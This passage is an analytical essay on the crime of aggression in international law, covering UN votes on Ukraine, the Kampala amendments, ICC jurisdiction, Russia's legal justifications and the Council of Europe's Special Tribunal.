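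The United Nations' *At 3-Year Mark of Russian Federation's Invasion* records the American argument that earlier resolutions "have failed to stop the war". France replied for the Europeans that a settlement reached without Ukraine and Europe would put force above law. The Assembly adopted the Ukrainian draft, with the United States and Russia both voting against it. The Assembly then amended the American draft to mention the full-scale invasion and Ukraine's territorial integrity, and the United States abstained on its own resolution. A Russian amendment about the "root causes" of the war failed by 71 votes to 31, according to UN Geneva (2025).

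| Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022: deplores Russia's aggression | 141 | 5 | 35 | For |
| February 2025: Ukrainian and European text | 93 | 18 | 65 | Against |
| February 2025: American text as amended | 93 | 8 | 73 | Abstained |
| February 2026: calls for an immediate ceasefire | 107 | 12 | 51 | Abstained |

The Security Council considered the American text on the same day in 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Debates Russian Federation’s Security Council Veto of European Amendments* reports that Russia vetoed two European amendments, on Ukraine's territorial integrity and on a just peace. A third, which would have mentioned the full-scale invasion, got too few votes to pass even without a veto. The Council then adopted the original American text, which called for peace but did not identify who had broken it, by ten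 votes to none. The five European members other than Russia abstained.

A year later the United States tried to remove the wording on territorial integrity from another Assembly resolution. Eleven members voted for the change and 69 against, with 62 abstentions, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *US abstains from vote on UN resolution supporting lasting peace in Ukraine* (2026). The Assembly still kept the wording, but almost as many members abstained as voted against the change.

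### The Court's silence on Congo

The International Court of Justice also avoided the word "aggression" in its 2005 ruling on Uganda's invasion of Congo, even though no state has a veto over its judges.

Two judges agreed with the result but criticised the omission. Nabil Elaraby of Egypt thought the Court should have decided whether the invasion met the 1974 Definition. In his view, the Council's political responsibility for peace did not stop the Court from answering a legal question. Bruno Simma of Germany asked why the Court would not "call a spade a spade". He argued that the Council might have political reasons for avoiding the word, but the Court exists to decide according to law.

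Judges Elaraby and Simma have the better argument, that the Court should have called Uganda's invasion aggression. The Court had already established the facts and rejected Uganda's plea of self-defence, so it had little left to decide. Because it didn't rule on aggression, governments have no judicial example from the case of how to apply the Definition to an invasion. The majority could reply that the word would have changed little, because Uganda was liable either way, and in 2022 the Court ordered it to pay Congo $325 million.

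### Is the definition optional?

Supporters of the Council's discretion argue that it keeps the great powers inside the system. Japan announced that it was leaving the League of Nations in 1933, after the Assembly condemned its conduct in Manchuria, and the League expelled the Soviet Union in 1939. The UN's founders needed both the United States and the Soviet Union. The veto also prevents the Council from ordering a war against a nuclear power.

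They also argue that discretion keeps a settlement possible, since a government may refuse to negotiate with a body that has called it a criminal. Several states made a similar point in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Marks ‘Grim’ Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine*, the United States warned that some of the resolution's language could distract from the peace talks. The Gulf states abstained because of those talks and said their mediation had helped free more than 4,000 prisoners of war.

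These arguments support discretion over how to respond to aggression more strongly than they support declining to say whether it occurred. Russia stayed in the UN after the Assembly named it the aggressor in 2022, and that July it signed an agreement, brokered by Turkey and the UN, to let Ukrainian grain through the Black Sea. It might have reacted differently to a finding by the Council, which can order sanctions, but such a finding does not oblige the Council to order any.

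Critics object that the Security Council's discretion makes the Definition optional. The Council may disregard it altogether, and Dinstein says it has. He explains that the Council is a political body whose members need a majority and must avoid a veto, so a legal definition has little influence on their bargaining. Lawyers now use the Definition mainly in arguments about self-defence, which was not its purpose.

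Pezzano believes the Security Council has a legal duty to identify aggression and act against it. Article 39 says that it "shall determine" whether aggression exists, and the ban on aggression is a peremptory norm, which organisations as well as states must help to uphold. Pezzano would accept a milder category if the Council takes effective measures, as it did over Kuwait. This is a reasonable reading of "shall", but the Council has behaved for eighty years as though it had no such duty. Even if the duty exists, no court can compel the Council to vote, and a permanent member can veto the finding.

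## What did the Kampala amendments make a crime?

The Security Council has left the meaning of "aggression" open, but a criminal court needs a definition before it can convict anyone. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, named aggression as one of the Court's four crimes, alongside genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, but did not allow the Court to try it until states had defined it. States agreed on a definition in June 2010, at a conference in Kampala, Uganda.

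### From Rome to Kampala

The negotiators at Rome disagreed about how to define aggression and whether the Security Council would have to act before the Court could, but most still wanted the crime in the treaty. Reisinger Coracini (2017), in *The Kampala Amendments on the Crime of Aggression Before Activation*, describes the compromise that removed the brackets around the crime in the last days of the conference. The treaty would name the crime at once, and states would settle its definition and the conditions for trying it later.

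Claus Kreß, a German law professor, took part in the talks that followed. In *The Kampala Compromise on the Crime of Aggression*, Kreß and von Holtzendorff (2010) write that a July 2002 discussion paper used the acts in the 1974 Definition as a starting point but left open whether to limit the crime further, to wars of aggression and attacks that led to occupation or annexation. A special working group under Christian Wenaweser of Liechtenstein took over in 2003 and did much of its work at informal meetings in Princeton. Many non-aligned states wanted the 1974 list with no further threshold, while many NATO members insisted on a higher one. By 2009 the group had copied the 1974 wording and added a threshold.

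The 1974 text was an awkward choice because the General Assembly had written it to guide the Security Council and had called only a *war* of aggression a crime. But it was the only definition the UN had adopted, and the overwhelming majority of states preferred it to the older idea of a war of aggression. The group could have required the attacking state to have a particular aim, much as the six Powers had wanted in 1969. Kreß and von Holtzendorff think this would probably have been better, but the group chose the threshold instead.

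The group copied Resolution 3314 selectively. Koh and Buchwald (2015), in *The Crime of Aggression*, point out that it left out the closing words of Article 1, "as set out in this Definition", which showed that some illegal force is not aggression. It also left out Article 2, which lets the Security Council disregard minor incidents. The crime therefore relies mainly on its threshold to exclude lesser uses of force. Omitting Article 2 also removed the first-use presumption, which suits a criminal trial, where the prosecutor must prove the case.

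The conference adopted the amendments by consensus shortly after midnight on 12 June 2010. It had stopped the clocks so that its last day would not officially end before then.

### The five things a prosecutor must prove

The new Article 8 bis and the Elements of Crimes, a guide for the judges, both appear in the ICC Review Conference's *The crime of aggression* (2010). Together they require the prosecutor to prove that:

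1. the accused was able, in practice, to control or direct a state's political or military action
2. the accused planned, prepared, initiated or executed an act of aggression
3. the state committed that act, for example by doing one of the seven things on the 1974 list
4. the act was, by its "character, gravity and scale", a manifest violation of the UN Charter
5. the accused knew the facts that made the force unlawful and the violation manifest

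### Who counts as a leader?

More than one person can meet the leadership requirement, so a president, a defence minister and a chief of staff might all be guilty. But the requirement is narrower than the one in the High Command Case, where the tribunal asked whether the accused could "shape or influence" policy. Heller (2021), in *Who Is Afraid of the Crime of Aggression?*, argues that many more people can influence a state's policy than can control it. Ernst von Weizsäcker, the state secretary of Nazi Germany's foreign office, had influence without control. An American tribunal convicted him over the invasion of Bohemia and Moravia even though his part "was not a controlling one". The conviction was later set aside on other grounds.

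A similar official might escape liability under Article 8 bis, and almost any banker or arms manufacturer would, however much they helped the invasion. Cuba had proposed also covering people who direct a state's economic actions, but the working group did not adopt the proposal.

Criminal courts can usually convict such people as accomplices, but another of the Kampala amendments, Article 25(3 bis), prevents this by applying the leadership requirement to accomplices too. Its main purpose was to protect ordinary soldiers, but it also protects the banker. Heller thinks that the leaders of a second state who help the attacker will usually escape conviction as well, because they do not control the attacking state. But if they let the attacker use their territory for the attack, their own state commits an act of aggression under clause (f), and a prosecutor could charge them with that.

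### What must the leader do and know?

The list "planning, preparation, initiation or execution" comes from the Nuremberg charter, which had "waging" instead of "execution". A plan alone is not enough, so if a general draws up an invasion and the government shelves it, nobody has committed the crime. Kreß and von Holtzendorff leave open whether the Court could punish some failed attacks as attempts, although Kreß doubts that the idea of an attempt fits an act that a whole state commits.

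The accused must have known the facts but need not have understood the law. A defence minister who orders an invasion, knowing that the neighbour has attacked nobody and that the Security Council has not authorised force, cannot escape conviction by producing a government lawyer's opinion that the invasion was legal. A minister misled by forged intelligence into believing that enemy missiles were already in the air would have a better defence, because that is a mistake about facts.

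Kreß and von Holtzendorff argue that leaders do not need a separate defence to protect them from punishment for honest mistakes about such disputed law. They say the threshold already excludes force whose legality is in real doubt, though this depends on what "manifest" means.

### Does "manifest" mean grave, clear or both?

A manifest violation might be a serious one, a plainly illegal one, or both. In ordinary English, "manifest" means clear or unmistakable. Koh and Buchwald add that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties uses it in a similar sense, for a violation that would be "objectively evident" to any state acting normally and in good faith. But a small violation can also be clear, so on this reading alone "manifest" would not exclude minor incidents. Koh and Buchwald believe the Court should try only wars of aggression, but the Kampala conference declined to say so.

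Kreß and von Holtzendorff think a use of force must be both serious and clearly illegal to meet the threshold. On their reading, gravity and scale measure how serious the force was, while "character" mainly concerns whether its illegality is reasonably uncontroversial. The negotiating record supports them. According to the report of a June 2008 working group meeting, supporters of the threshold wanted it to exclude cases that were not grave enough or fell "within a grey area". A letter from March 2010, before the conference, published by the American Branch of the International Law Association (2020), describes the draft in the same way.

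The limits of the grey area are harder to define. Andreas Paulus, a German international lawyer whom Heller quotes, calls the word "character" "so indeterminate that it is almost meaningless". Kreß has suggested that force is not criminal if a reasonable international lawyer could think it lawful. Heller objects that a government can always find such a lawyer, and cites a respected scholar who has defended the annexation of territory taken in self-defence. He would look instead at the views of states, because they make international law. He compares the threshold to an inkblot in which scholars see an exemption for whatever force they approve of. The exemptions they have suggested include strikes against threats that are not imminent, attacks under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, and invasions to restore an elected government.

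Heller makes a good objection to Kreß's test, but it does not show that the threshold is only about seriousness. The Court could instead ask whether a substantial number of states had accepted the legal argument before the attack. This would be easier to check than the opinions of reasonable lawyers, though the judges would still have to decide how many states were enough.

### The American understandings

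The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute, and under President George W. Bush it stayed away from the working group. By the time it returned to the talks in late 2009, the other states had nearly settled the definition. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Kampala conference that his government was unhappy with the text. He did not insist on changing it, but suggested "understandings", or agreed statements on how to interpret the amendments.

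The American delegation circulated six draft understandings on how to interpret the amendments on 7 June. Kreß, whose delegation had the job of finding a compromise, cut them to three. One, which limited the definition to the purposes of the Rome Statute, drew few objections.

Another proposed understanding would have required judges to consider "the purposes for which force was used" when deciding whether a state had committed aggression. According to *Kampala Diary 9/6/10* (2010), a blog by someone who was in the room, Iran asked what this meant. William Lietzau, for the United States, said it would cover an accidental violation of airspace or "humanitarian action". China and Ecuador also had doubts, and the Americans dropped the phrase, as the negotiators of 1974 had dropped a similar one. The conference adopted a version, the sixth understanding, that requires judges to consider "all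 the circumstances of each particular case", including the gravity of the acts and their consequences.

The draft of the seventh understanding, which concerns the threshold, required each of the three components to be enough on its own to make a violation manifest. Canada objected that an attack might fall just short on one component and far exceed what was needed on the other two. The agreed text says that the three components together must justify the finding, and that "No one component can be significant enough to satisfy the manifest standard by itself."

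Suppose a team of ten commandos blows up a dam and drowns thousands of people. The consequences are extremely grave and the illegality is plain, but the operation was small. The diary's author thinks that two of the three components, "character, gravity and scale", are now enough for a manifest violation. Koh and Buchwald think that all three must be present. Kreß and von Holtzendorff think that judges must always consider all three, which can be present to different degrees, but that the illegality must always be reasonably uncontroversial. Their reading fits the text best because it gives effect to the word "and", and it explains why Canada wanted the change. On this reading, blowing up the dam could be a manifest violation if the judges found that the level of planning and explosives gave the operation enough scale.

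### Must the judges follow the understandings?

A few days after the conference, Heller argued in *Are the Aggression “Understandings” Valid?* (Opinio Juris, 2010) that the judges should ignore the understandings, because they are not among the sources of law that the Rome Statute lists for the Court to apply. Without the seventh understanding, the Court could weigh the components against each other and treat a very grave attack as manifest despite its small scale. Heller therefore thought that making that understanding binding would change the law, and that seven-eighths of the member states would first have to ratify the change. Fewer than 80 of the 111 members were present when the conference adopted the package. *The Uncertain Legal Status of the Aggression Understandings* (Heller, 2011) adds that the delegates never discussed the understandings' legal status.

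Marko Milanovic replied that the understandings are not law in themselves, but that anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of what its parties agreed it means. He has the stronger case. The resolution that adopted the amendments also adopted the understandings "regarding the interpretation" of them. The seventh understanding also narrows the crime, and the Rome Statute requires judges to resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused. A court that convicted a leader on one component alone would have to disregard both that understanding and the Statute's rule on ambiguity.

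### The proposal to protect humanitarian intervention

One of the understandings that Kreß dropped would have stated that people who use force to prevent genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity do not commit a manifest violation of the Charter. Koh argued that such people should not risk prosecution, whatever states thought about the legality of their actions.

Kreß and von Holtzendorff report that there was "not even a distant chance" of agreement on the American proposal. They say that states mainly objected to settling such an important question in the last hours of a conference, and did not necessarily disagree with the Americans on the substance. The diary's author was "very pleased" that the proposal was dropped.

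Its rejection leaves the question open. Barriga and Grover (2011), in *A Historic Breakthrough on the Crime of Aggression*, maintain that a genuine humanitarian intervention would not be a manifest violation, because its legality is at least debatable. Heller answers that only Britain and Denmark have ever affirmed that such intervention is lawful, while more than 120 states have called it unlawful. If the views of states decide the matter, Heller is right about the law. But a defendant could still point out that several of the threshold's negotiators expected it to exclude such cases, and ask for the benefit of the doubt.

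Koh and Buchwald worried that the uncertainty would discourage governments from stopping atrocities, and mentioned anecdotal evidence that it had already done so in Syria. That evidence is thin, because in 2015 the Court could not yet try anyone for aggression.

### Is the list of acts open?

People must be able to find out beforehand what the criminal law forbids. The Security Council can add to the 1974 list of acts of aggression, but it does not imprison people.

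The Kampala text does not repeat the Security Council's power under Resolution 3314 to treat other acts as aggression, but it does not clearly close the list of acts either. Article 8 bis first describes an act of aggression in general terms, then provides that "any of the following acts" qualifies and lists seven. Judges can convict for other acts that fit the general description only if the list is open. Supporters of the draft told the working group in 2008 that it was open "at least to a certain extent", for acts of similar nature and gravity. Kreß and von Holtzendorff call the list "semi-closed" and think the general description gives enough warning of what is criminal. They note that Kai Ambos, a German criminal lawyer, disagrees.

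Whether the list of seven acts is closed or open would matter if a leader left private guards in control of a foreign airfield. As long as the guards attack nobody, their presence fits none of the acts. If the list is closed, a court would have to acquit the leader. If it is open, a prosecutor could argue that the state was using armed force against its neighbour's sovereignty, and the leader could not have been sure in advance whether that argument would succeed. Acquittal is the safer result because the Rome Statute forbids judges to extend a crime by analogy.

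Michael Glennon, an American law professor, thinks the whole definition is too vague. In *The Blank-Prose Crime of Aggression*, he argues that every US president since John F. Kennedy could have faced prosecution if the definition had been in force. He also complains that the definition doesn't state that the force must be illegal, so even self-defence might be an "act of aggression". Kreß and von Holtzendorff answer convincingly that lawful force cannot be a manifest violation of the Charter.

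A vague threshold is less troubling than an open list of acts with no threshold, because the threshold can only exclude conduct from the crime. A leader who is unsure whether an operation would cross it can avoid the risk by not using force. For the same reason, Koh and Buchwald feared that the vagueness would deter leaders from using force to rescue people.

### A raid, a rescue and an invasion

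Suppose thirty soldiers from Northland cross into Southland at night, burn down a police post, kill two officers and go home within the hour. Northland has no excuse for attacking Southland's territory, so the attack is clearly illegal in character. But its gravity and scale are low, and under the seventh understanding clear illegality alone is not enough. Northland must compensate Southland, but its defence minister has not committed the crime of aggression. Paulus thinks the gravity and scale requirements are there to exclude this kind of incursion.

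Suppose Northland sends 4,000 troops, with air support, into a province of Southland where militias are massacring villagers. The Security Council has not authorised the operation. Northland's forces kill 300 people, stop the massacres and leave after three months. The operation is probably grave and large enough to be a crime of aggression, so whether it is one depends on its character. By Kreß's test, Northland's leaders are not guilty, because reasonable lawyers disagree about whether such a rescue is lawful. Heller would find a manifest violation. If Northland had kept the province, or if its ministers had known that there were no massacres, its leaders could hardly rely on the debate about genuine rescues.

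Finally, suppose Northland invades with 150,000 soldiers to replace Southland's government. Its ministers claim that Southland was about to attack, but they had read intelligence reports that it was not. All three components are present, and the ministers knew the facts, so they are guilty even if every government lawyer approved the plan. A colonel who read the same reports and led the first tanks over the border is not guilty of aggression, because a colonel does not direct what the state does.

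## Which courts can try leaders for aggression?

A minister who knowingly orders an unlawful invasion commits a crime under the Kampala definition, but very few courts can try that minister. The International Criminal Court can normally try genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes if they took place in a country that has joined the Rome Statute, or if the accused is a citizen of one. States set narrower conditions for aggression in Articles 15 bis and 15 ter of the Statute and tightened them further in 2017.

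### How an aggression case can reach the Court

Article 15 ter covers cases that the UN Security Council refers to the Court. The Council can refer a war between any states, whether or not they have joined the Rome Statute, so in theory the Court could try any leader this way. But a permanent member can veto the referral of its own leaders or an ally's. The Council has referred only two situations to the Court, Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011, and neither concerned aggression.

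Article 15 bis covers cases that a member state refers or that the prosecutor opens independently. The procedure is as follows:

1. The prosecutor finds a reasonable basis for an investigation, and checks whether the Security Council has determined that the state concerned committed an act of aggression.
2. If the Council has done so, the prosecutor may proceed.
3. If the Council makes no such determination within six months, the prosecutor may still proceed with the authorisation of the Court's pre-trial judges.
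4. The Council can suspend the investigation for a year at a time, but only by adopting a resolution.

The permanent members of the Security Council had wanted no case to go ahead without the Council's approval. Under Article 15 bis, however, one permanent member's veto can keep an investigation going by blocking an attempt to suspend it. The ICC judges also decide for themselves whether aggression occurred, whatever the Council has found.

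The permanent members of the Security Council got more of what they wanted on whose leaders the Court can try. The Court cannot try aggression committed by citizens of a state outside the Rome Statute, or on that state's territory, unless the Council refers the case. This protects American, Chinese, Indian, Iranian, Israeli and Russian leaders, as well as the leader of a member state who invades one of those countries. A member state can also opt out by declaring beforehand that it does not accept the Court's jurisdiction over its own acts of aggression, as Kenya did in 2015.

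### The 2017 activation decision

The Kampala conference delayed the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction over aggression until thirty states had ratified the amendments and the Court's members had taken a further decision after 1 January 2017. Palestine became the thirtieth state to ratify them in 2016, and the members met in New York in December 2017 to consider that decision.

States disagreed about whether the Court could try the leaders of a state that had joined the Rome Statute but had neither ratified the amendments nor opted out. Liechtenstein, Switzerland and others thought it could if that state attacked one that had ratified. They argued that the opt-out would otherwise be almost pointless, since a state could avoid the Court's jurisdiction by doing nothing. Britain and France relied on the Statute's general rule that the Court cannot try a new crime committed by the citizens,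 or on the territory, of a member that has not accepted it.

Both sides had a good textual argument, but Britain and France had the stronger negotiating position because the other members wanted a consensus and were running out of time. The decision activated the Court's jurisdiction from 17 July 2018. It confirmed that, without a Council referral, the Court may not try aggression committed by a citizen of a member that has not ratified the amendments, or on that member's territory. It also reaffirmed the independence of the judges, and some lawyers conclude that the Court could still adopt the wider reading, though it would be bold to do so against the recorded agreement of its members.

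Since 2017, both the attacking state and the victim state must have ratified the Kampala amendments before the International Criminal Court can try a leader for aggression. Germany and Poland have both ratified them, so the Court could try a German chancellor who invaded Poland. Most states that have ratified the amendments have neighbours that do not fear an invasion from them.

### The 2025 review

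Members reviewed the amendments in New York in July 2025. According to the Assembly of States Parties' *The review of the amendments on the crime of aggression* (2025), 49 of the 125 members had ratified them by then, and the Court had opened no investigations into aggression.

Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed an amendment to bring the Court's jurisdiction over aggression closer to its jurisdiction over the other crimes. The Court could try a leader if either the attacked state or the accused's own state had ratified the Kampala amendments or accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The proposal would also remove the opt-out and the exclusion of states outside the Rome Statute. The table shows when the Court could try the attacker's leaders without a referral from the Security Council.

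| Attacker | Victim | Since 2017 | Under the 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has ratified the amendments | Has ratified the amendments | Yes, unless the attacker opted out | Yes |
| Has ratified the amendments | Member that has not ratified them | No | Yes |
| Has ratified the amendments | Outside the Rome Statute | No | Yes |
| Member that has not ratified them | Has ratified the amendments | No | Yes |
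| Outside the Rome Statute | Has ratified the amendments | No | Yes |
| Has not ratified them | Has not ratified them | No | Only if one of the two accepts the Court's jurisdiction |

Supporters of the proposal see a gap in the law. The Court can try a Russian officer for shelling a Ukrainian hospital, but it cannot try Russia's leaders for starting the war. A small state that ratifies the amendments also gains no protection against a larger neighbour that stays outside the Statute, even though such protection is its best reason to ratify.

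Opponents, including Britain and France, regard the present rules as a balance that states agreed at Kampala and confirmed in 2017. Their main concern is consent. Convicting a leader of aggression, unlike convicting a soldier of murdering prisoners, requires a court to find that the leader's state broke the UN Charter, and states are used to having such questions decided only by courts they have accepted. Opponents also wanted more states to ratify the existing rules before changing them, since most members had not yet done so. The Court was also in a weak position to antagonize more states, because the United States had imposed sanctions on its prosecutor and several of its judges that year.

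The argument that the Court needs the consent of a leader's state to try him for aggression has some weight, but not enough to establish that conclusion. A state already has the right to try foreigners for crimes on its own territory, and it can let the Court exercise that right for genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes without asking the foreigners' government. War crimes trials can also expose a government's policy, for instance when the charge concerns a campaign of attacks on a country's power stations.

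The meeting did not adopt the amendment, as ASIL notes. Supporters could not get a consensus, and adopting it by vote would have required the support of two-thirds of all members, or 84 states. The members committed to the aim of strengthening the Court's jurisdiction, set up a working subgroup, and scheduled a meeting for 2027 and a special session for 2029.

### Russia's justifications for invading Ukraine

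The gap matters most for Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In a speech on 24 February 2022, President Vladimir Putin invoked Article 51 of the UN Charter, and Russia sent the text to the Security Council as its report of self-defence. Putin said Russia was helping the "people's republics" of Donetsk and Luhansk, which it had recognised as states three days earlier. He claimed that Russia faced a threat to its existence from NATO's expansion and from Ukraine, which he said would attack sooner or later. He also claimed that Russia was stopping a genocide of people in the Donbas, and said it would "demilitarise and denazify" Ukraine.

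Russia's conduct fits most of the list in Article 3 of the 1974 Definition. Its army invaded Ukraine and occupied part of it, its missiles struck Ukrainian cities, its navy closed Ukrainian ports, and in September 2022 it declared four more regions annexed. Belarus let Russian troops attack from its territory, which clause (f) describes. Russia also invaded first, so under Article 2 it is the presumed aggressor unless the Charter permitted the invasion.

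Russia's claim to be defending Donetsk and Luhansk comes closest to a recognised legal argument. A note to Article 1 says that a "State" does not depend on recognition, so Russia could argue that it did not matter that other governments refused to recognise the two republics. But a territory is not independent if a foreign power has detached it from a neighbouring state and sustains it with its own troops. Stalin's government had tried something similar in Finland in 1939. Even if the republics had been states, defending them would not have required sending armoured columns towards Kyiv.

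The argument about NATO is a claim of preventive self-defence. NATO had promised in 2008 that Ukraine would eventually become a member but had set no date, and Ukraine was not about to attack Russia.

Russia's charge of genocide had little evidence to support it. The UN's human rights office counted 25 civilian deaths in the Donbas conflict in 2021, across both sides of the front line. Ukraine took the accusation to the International Court of Justice, which said in March 2022 that it had seen no evidence for it. The court also doubted that the Genocide Convention allowed one state to use force in another to prevent genocide. It ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its military operations, but Russia did not comply. In February 2024 the court held that it had no jurisdiction over the legality of the invasion itself, because the Convention did not cover that question.

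"Denazification" meant replacing Ukraine's elected government, which is an attack on a state's political independence under Article 1. This goal weakens Russia's other arguments, because protecting the Donbas would not have required a change of government.

The International Criminal Court cannot try anyone for the crime of aggression over Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine became a member of the Court in January 2025, but Russia is not a member and can veto a referral by the Security Council. The Court has issued arrest warrants for six Russians, including Putin, for other crimes. Even if states adopted the proposed amendment on the Court's jurisdiction over aggression in 2029, it would probably not cover the decision to invade in 2022.

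### Trials in Ukrainian courts

Ukraine can try aggression in its own courts. Article 437 of its criminal code punishes planning, preparing, starting and waging an aggressive war, and Ukrainian courts have used it since the fighting of 2014. In April 2016 a Kyiv court sentenced two Russian soldiers captured in the Luhansk region, Yevgeny Yerofeyev and Aleksandr Aleksandrov, to fourteen years in prison for offences that included waging aggressive war. Ukraine exchanged them the following month for Nadiya Savchenko, a Ukrainian pilot held in Russia. In January 2019 another Kyiv court convicted former president Viktor Yanukovych, who had fled to Russia, of treason and complicity in aggressive war, and sentenced him in his absence to thirteen years.

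The verdict against the two soldiers is hard to reconcile with international practice, which treats aggression as a leaders' crime. Soldiers who obey the laws of war are not supposed to go to prison merely for fighting on the wrong side, and soldiers who expect prison anyway have less reason to obey those laws. In February 2024 Ukraine's Supreme Court corrected this by holding that Article 437 applies only to people who can control or direct political or military action, or who substantially influence political, military, economic or similar affairs.

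Ukraine's test for who can commit aggression is wider than the Kampala definition and closer to the "shape or influence" test from the High Command Case. A Ukrainian court could therefore convict an arms manufacturer or a propagandist whom the International Criminal Court would have to acquit.

Ukrainian prosecutors have named hundreds of suspects in their main case about the invasion, including ministers, members of parliament and commanders. But international law bars national courts from trying a foreign country's serving president, prime minister or foreign minister. A judgment from the invaded country's courts also carries less authority abroad, even if the trial is fair.

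### The Special Tribunal's statute

Within days of Russia's invasion, the lawyer Philippe Sands proposed a separate tribunal for the crime of aggression against Ukraine. Governments argued for three years about its form. Ukraine wanted a fully international court backed by the UN General Assembly, while the United States, Britain and Germany leaned towards one based in Ukraine's legal system. They compromised on a tribunal set up through the Council of Europe. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states, is separate from the European Union and expelled Russia in March 2022. President Volodymyr Zelensky and the Council's secretary general, Alain Berset, signed the founding agreement in Strasbourg on 25 June 2025.

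The agreement and the tribunal's statute, reprinted in *Agreement Between The Council Of Eur. And Ukr* (2026), base the tribunal's authority on Ukraine's right to try crimes committed on its territory. In effect, Ukraine lets international judges exercise that right, so the tribunal does not need Russia's consent or a Security Council vote. Cases begin when Ukraine's prosecutor general refers evidence about particular people. The tribunal's prosecutor then decides independently whether to investigate. Three judges hear the trial, five hear any appeal, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

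The statute copies the Kampala definition, including the leadership requirement and the threshold of a manifest violation, with a few changes:

- It omits the list of seven acts. The general description of an act of aggression is enough, so the judges do not have to decide whether the list is closed.
- The judges must take account of the 1974 Definition and of the General Assembly's resolutions on Ukraine when they decide whether the violation was manifest.
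- An act that passes the threshold also counts as a "war of aggression". This connects the new crime with the wording of the Nuremberg charter and of Ukraine's own code.
- The statute expressly covers attempts.

A defence lawyer could argue that the reference to the General Assembly's resolutions lets governments decide part of the case before it begins, because several of the resolutions already call the invasion aggression. But the judges need only take the resolutions "into account", and the prosecutor must still prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The judges would be wise to reach their own finding before turning to the resolutions, and the facts are strong enough to support one.

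The Council of Europe's *What is the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine?* says that non-Russians, such as Belarusians or North Koreans, could also face charges if they played a significant role. But the process starts with a Ukrainian referral, and Lithuania's former deputy foreign minister, Gabija Grigaitė-Daugirdė, has asked what would happen if Ukraine decided for political reasons not to refer the Belarusian president, Alexander Lukashenko. *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its “skeleton phase”* (2026) reports her question and quotes Reisinger Coracini on the "built-in tension" between an independent prosecutor and a state that supplies the cases.

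### Serving leaders and trials in absence

The statute removes functional immunity, which protects officials from foreign courts for what they did in their official role, even after they leave office. It leaves in place personal immunity, which protects a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister from foreign courts for any act, but only while they hold office. In Russia's case, personal immunity covers President Vladimir Putin, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin and Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov.

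The prosecutor may investigate these three and draw up an indictment, but may not use measures of constraint against them. The pre-trial judge must then suspend the case until the person leaves office or Russia waives the immunity. The prosecutor can at least publish a formal document setting out the charges and the facts. The introduction printed with the agreement misleadingly says that the statute removes head-of-state immunity. High office is no defence at trial, but it can postpone the trial indefinitely.

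Other leaders have no such protection, and the tribunal can try them in their absence if the interests of justice require it. The accused must have clearly waived the right to attend, or the tribunal must have taken all reasonable steps to inform them and secure their appearance. A defence lawyer must take part, and anyone convicted in absence can demand a new trial if they later appear in person. The tribunal could therefore convict Valery Gerasimov, the chief of Russia's general staff, while Putin remained in office. It could not use this procedure against Putin, because the judge cannot confirm the indictment that must come first.

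Unlike the tribunal, the International Criminal Court does not recognise the immunity of a serving president, so it could issue a warrant for Putin in 2023. However, it cannot hold a trial without the accused, which the tribunal can do. If the court has a suspect in custody, its case takes priority over the tribunal's.

Leaving the three most powerful suspects out of reach is a serious concession in a tribunal for a leaders' crime. The drafters made it because those suspects' immunity might hold. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister was immune from foreign national courts, though not necessarily from "certain international criminal courts". A tribunal created by Ukraine and a regional organisation may not qualify as one of these, and a conviction that a later court set aside would help Russia more than a delay would. Unlike immunity, an amnesty would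 not stop the tribunal. This could complicate a peace settlement, since an American plan of November 2025 offered a full amnesty to everyone involved in the war.

### Ten states by late 2026

As of early December 2026, the tribunal had no judges, no prosecutor and no agreed budget. On 15 May, 36 states and the European Union adopted an agreement to finance and manage it. Thirty-four of the states belong to the Council of Europe, and the others are Australia and Costa Rica. Twelve Council of Europe members, including Hungary, Serbia and Turkey, did not take part.

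Each participant must then complete its national procedures. Ukraine became the tenth state to do so when its parliament approved the agreement on 25 November, according to h.ua's *Рада ратифікувала приєднання України до угоди про Керівний комітет Спеціального трибуналу* (2026), a summary of Ukrainian news reports. Zelensky signed the law three days later. The other nine states were Britain, Estonia, Iceland, Lithuania, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden.

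The decision of 15 May, in the Council of Europe's *Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression against Ukraine* (2026), requires the number of participating states to be "higher than 16". They must include the largest contributors and find the budget acceptable. At least seven more states are therefore needed, rather than the six implied by Ukrainian media, which usually report a threshold of sixteen. France, Germany and Italy, which would normally be among the largest contributors, were not yet on the list.

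More than three-quarters of the states in the May agreement had made their commitment conditional on a budget that nobody had yet drawn up. Just Security's *Ukraine and the Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression* was therefore premature in crediting the agreement with ensuring the tribunal's "long-term financial viability". The European Union is paying 10 million euros for an advance team to prepare the budget.

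In early December, Ukraine and the Netherlands discussed the special tribunal's budget and a building for it in The Hague, and they aim to bring the agreement into force in 2027, according to h.ua's *Україна та Нідерланди обговорили практичні кроки запуску Спецтрибуналу в Гаазі* (2026). In the first phase, which officials call the "skeleton" tribunal, the participants will elect fifteen judges, who will elect a registrar. Indictments and trials can begin only in a second phase, which requires a two-thirds vote and the consent of every major contributor.

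### Is the tribunal selective?

The most common criticism of the tribunal is that it applies the law only to one enemy of the West. Nobody created a tribunal for the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and nobody has proposed a serious one for the American attacks on Venezuela and Iran in 2026. Kevin Jon Heller, among others, has objected to a special court for Russia on these grounds. The tribunal's management adds to the suspicion of bias, because membership is open mainly to states that have supported Ukraine at the UN or in the Council of Europe, and those states elect the judges.

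Defenders reply that the Nuremberg tribunal tried only the losing side, yet its judgment is the basis of the modern crime. They also argue that a leader who ordered an unlawful invasion is no less guilty because others escaped trial. The statute bars judges from taking instructions from governments, and an independent panel recommends candidates for judge.

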